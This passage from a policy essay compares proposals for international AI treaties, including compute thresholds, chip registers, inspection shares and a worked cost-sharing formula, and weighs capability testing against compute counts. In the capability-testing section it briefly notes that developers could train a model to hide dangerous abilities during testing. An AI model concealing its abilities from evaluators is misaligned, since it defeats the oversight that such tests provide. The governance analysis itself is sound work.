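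A treaty would need those countries' consent, which removes part of the problem. The rest came from how the bureau chose its partners. It assigned countries to groups without regard to their compute, and picked partners for their safeguards against diversion and for how it expected their companies to use AI. The list included Spain but not Portugal. A government left off the list had no calculation it could repeat to check whether the decision was fair. Judge Xue made the same complaint about the categories in climate law.

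### The same limits for every state

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. States would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

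A companion treaty text, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, sets the rules on chips. Each party would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into sites that it had declared to an international agency, which would monitor them. Running at half of peak speed, an exempt cluster of 16 H100s could pass the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP unreported in about 15 days, but would need about four years to reach the banned level of 10^24.

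The companion text also specifies how to count operations and how to change thresholds quickly, which most proposals do not. It counts operations either as their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic or as the total in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by switching formats. The agency's director could change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless a majority of the agency's council approved it.

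Scher and colleagues give three reasons for setting the thresholds far below the frontier. First, nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would do enormous harm. Second, some models close to the frontier in 2025 used only a little more than 10^24 FLOP. They estimate about 4×10^24 for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5×10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Third, they expect that by the time any agreement takes effect, better algorithms will let a run of 10^24 FLOP produce a much stronger model than it does now.

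The last reason also counts against the limit. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, a developer could match both of those models within about a year and a half without exceeding 10^24. The draft therefore also restricts research on algorithms, which is much harder to inspect than a data centre.

Every state would have the same limits. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to cover all countries, because an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before someone else did. Equal limits make sense for a ban because if one state could train larger models than the others, the others would have little reason to stop.

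A state with seven times as many chips would still have far more to move and declare. Members would also have unequal power. In the paper, the United States and China are the first members of the executive council, while the companion text reserves five of fifteen council seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The companion text funds the agency's budget on a scale derived from the UN's, with a floor and a ceiling, so members would pay mainly according to their income even though the treaty counts almost every AI chip in the world.

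### Plan A and the untracked chips

*AI 2040: Plan A* relies even more heavily on counting chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in July 2026 as a year-by-year scenario of what it thinks governments should do. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would jointly track 98.5% of AI chips through audited data centres, and each could check the other. AI would advance quickly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s the two countries would pause at models equal to human geniuses to allow for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and later deploy millions of them. Buteau, in *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*, reads the scenario as an argument that governments need a compute treaty in place of voluntary promises by AI companies.

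The two powers would have reciprocal duties despite having very different stocks of compute, so the untracked 1.5% would matter differently to each. If the world total is 20 million H100-equivalents, the untracked share is 300,000. That would be about 2% of the US stock if all of it were in the United States. China is estimated to have about a tenth of the world's compute, so the same chips would be 15% of its stock if they were all there. American negotiators would probably ask for a tighter margin on Chinese chips than on their own, and Chinese negotiators would probably refuse.

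The 1.5% margin is also about as many chips as xAI has in its Colossus 1 data centre. Dispersed chips couldn't train one large model together, but if the world's stock tripled every year, 1.5% of it would be 8 million chips after three years. A treaty would do better to limit the number of untracked chips than their share of the world's stock.

Reaching 98.5% would be hard. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 made up 3.3% of the world total, and even its lowest estimate would use up nearly all of the 1.5% margin. China could declare these chips if it joined, but other governments would have to trust the declaration.

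The plan aims for verification that does not depend on trust, but Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each side would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its compute, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, and the bodies that settle disputes. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, many of the systems needed do not exist yet, and work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Verification also cannot explain why either government should stay in the agreement as its leaders and relative power change. The plan assumes that the necessary technology would take one or two years to develop and that nobody could build up compute that inspectors could not track for about ten years.

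Other critics worry more about efficient algorithms, which would make small, unmonitored clusters dangerous. Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress, but it would also require developers to publish their ideas, so a breakthrough would reach everyone at once. Its supporters reply that most algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute for experiments. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models does not settle whether they are right, because the company trained fairly small models while spending heavily on research compute.

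### A combined rule with numbers

Neither proposal sets a state's duties by its weight in AI. The hypothetical rule below shows how a treaty might do so with both counts. In this example, all 190 or so states join, and the inspectorate has a budget of $200 million and 1,000 inspection days a year.

A state takes on the model duties if its developers have completed at least one run of 10^25 FLOP or more in the past three years. It must then report each such run before it starts, test the model, and share the results with the treaty body. Every state registers its large clusters, and the inspectorate divides its inspection days in proportion to each state's share of the world's AI compute. Each state also pays

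c_i = f + s_i × (B − n × f)

where B is the budget, n the number of members, s_i the state's share of compute, and f a minimum payment, here $20,000. The minimum payments raise $3.8 million and the states divide the other $196.2 million by share. This always adds up to the full budget, and there is no point at which a small state's bill suddenly jumps.

The run counts and the American and Chinese shares come from the Epoch AI data described earlier. There are no reliable public figures for France's or Malaysia's share, so the table assumes 1% for each. Malaysia's 1% is close to the share that the chips Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites would represent if they were recent models.

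| State | Runs of at least 10^25 FLOP | Model duties | Share of compute | Inspection days | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | Yes | 72% | 720 | $141.3 million |
| China | 4 | Yes | 10% | 100 | $19.6 million |
| France | 2 | Yes | 1% (assumed) | 10 | $2.0 million |
| Malaysia | 0 | No | 1% (assumed) | 10 | $2.0 million |
| A state with no AI chips | 0 | No | 0% | 0 | $20,000 |

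France and Malaysia pay the same amount and receive the same number of inspections, but only France has to test models. If the treaty used shares alone, either Malaysia would have to set up an institute to test models its companies do not make, or France could skip the tests.

Raising the gate from 10^25 to 10^26 would leave only the United States with model duties and would not change the payments. Counting chips by owner instead of by location would reduce China's payment to about $10 million, while using the list of known clusters, where China's share is 15%, would raise it to about $29 million. Neither change would affect China's model duties.

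A real treaty would probably also need separate lines for entering and leaving the model duties, and perhaps a ceiling on the largest payment.

### Two numbers to argue about

One objection to using both counts is that it gives states more to dispute than a single count would. Negotiators would have to define both a training run and an AI chip, rather than just one of them, and agree on how to attribute each to a state and who checks the figures.

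In practice, the saving would be smaller than that, because even a treaty that counted only runs would need a register of chips to find undeclared runs, and calculating shares from that register would take little extra work. However, a treaty that only divided costs by share of compute could manage without any record of training runs.

Separating the duties also lowers the stakes of each dispute. Under the combined rule, the Saudi government would still escape the model duties if its single run were estimated to be smaller, but its payment would not change.

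Reported training runs can also help reveal undeclared chips. Suppose a state declares 5,000 H100-equivalents and one of its developers reports a run of 10^26 FLOP that took six months. At half of peak speed, those chips would have needed about 15 months. Either the state has undeclared chips or the developer rented some in another state, whose register should list them. A large chip count with no reported runs does not show that a state is hiding runs, since it may be using the chips for something else.

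A harder objection to answer is that each state will argue for whichever measure lowers its burden. France would pay less if members divided the budget by compute share, and Malaysia would pay less if they divided it by training runs. If the treaty copied the UN's income-based scale, the United States would pay $44 million, nearly $100 million less than under the combined rule, and China would pay about $40 million, twice as much as under that rule. So American negotiators would have a reason to prefer income as the measure, and Chinese negotiators would have a reason to prefer compute.

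Every way of dividing costs invites this kind of argument, including using a single measure. Negotiators can specify in the treaty which measure governs which duty, leaving the treaty body only the yearly arithmetic. A state could then argue for a better deal once, during negotiations, but could not switch measures when its circumstances changed. Having two kinds of duty might help the bargaining. For example, the United States could agree to make a large payment in return for a threshold low enough to put model duties on China. None of this would work if the states that benefit from a low figure also controlled the evidence for it.

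### Measuring what models can do

Some critics would replace compute counts with tests of what models can do. Hooker's criticism and the disclosures by Kaplan and McCandlish lend some support to this approach, since tests would also catch a dangerous model that took little compute to train. In the Diffusion Framework, the Bureau of Industry and Security defended compute only as a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures as they became available.

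The framework already relied on capabilities in one respect. A closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations needed no licence if the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy judged it weaker than the best open-weight model. Officials would also estimate how many operations it took to match the best open model on a set of common benchmarks, and closed models that used fewer would be exempt. If someone published an open model that took 3×10^26 operations to match, the licensing threshold would in effect rise from 10^26 to 3×10^26.

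Exempting closed models that are weaker than the strongest published model makes sense for export controls, because blocking a model's export achieves little if anyone can download a stronger one. It would be a poor rule for a safety treaty, because publishing a dangerous model would release every weaker closed model from its duties without making those models any safer. A state could also publish a strong model to raise the threshold for its own companies.

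A treaty could instead require tests of each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and put duties on any state whose developers had a model with one of these abilities. In the combined rule, these tests would replace the gate of 10^25 FLOP. But the duties would then begin only once the model existed, a delay that compute thresholds are meant to avoid. Developers could also train a model to hide these abilities during testing. A government that suspected its rivals of this would want its own experts to run the tests, and few governments would give foreign experts that much access to their best models.

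The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website combines the two approaches. Any run above 10^22 FLOP must be reported in advance, along with its training code, and the agency can ask for copies of the model during training. If monitoring shows worrying abilities or behaviour, the agency can order a pause. The agency therefore uses compute to choose which runs to inspect and bases its next steps on what inspectors find, much as Heim and Koessler recommend for domestic regulators.

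Capability tests could replace the count of runs but not the share of compute, because they don't show how many copies of a model a state could run or how many data centres inspectors would have to visit.
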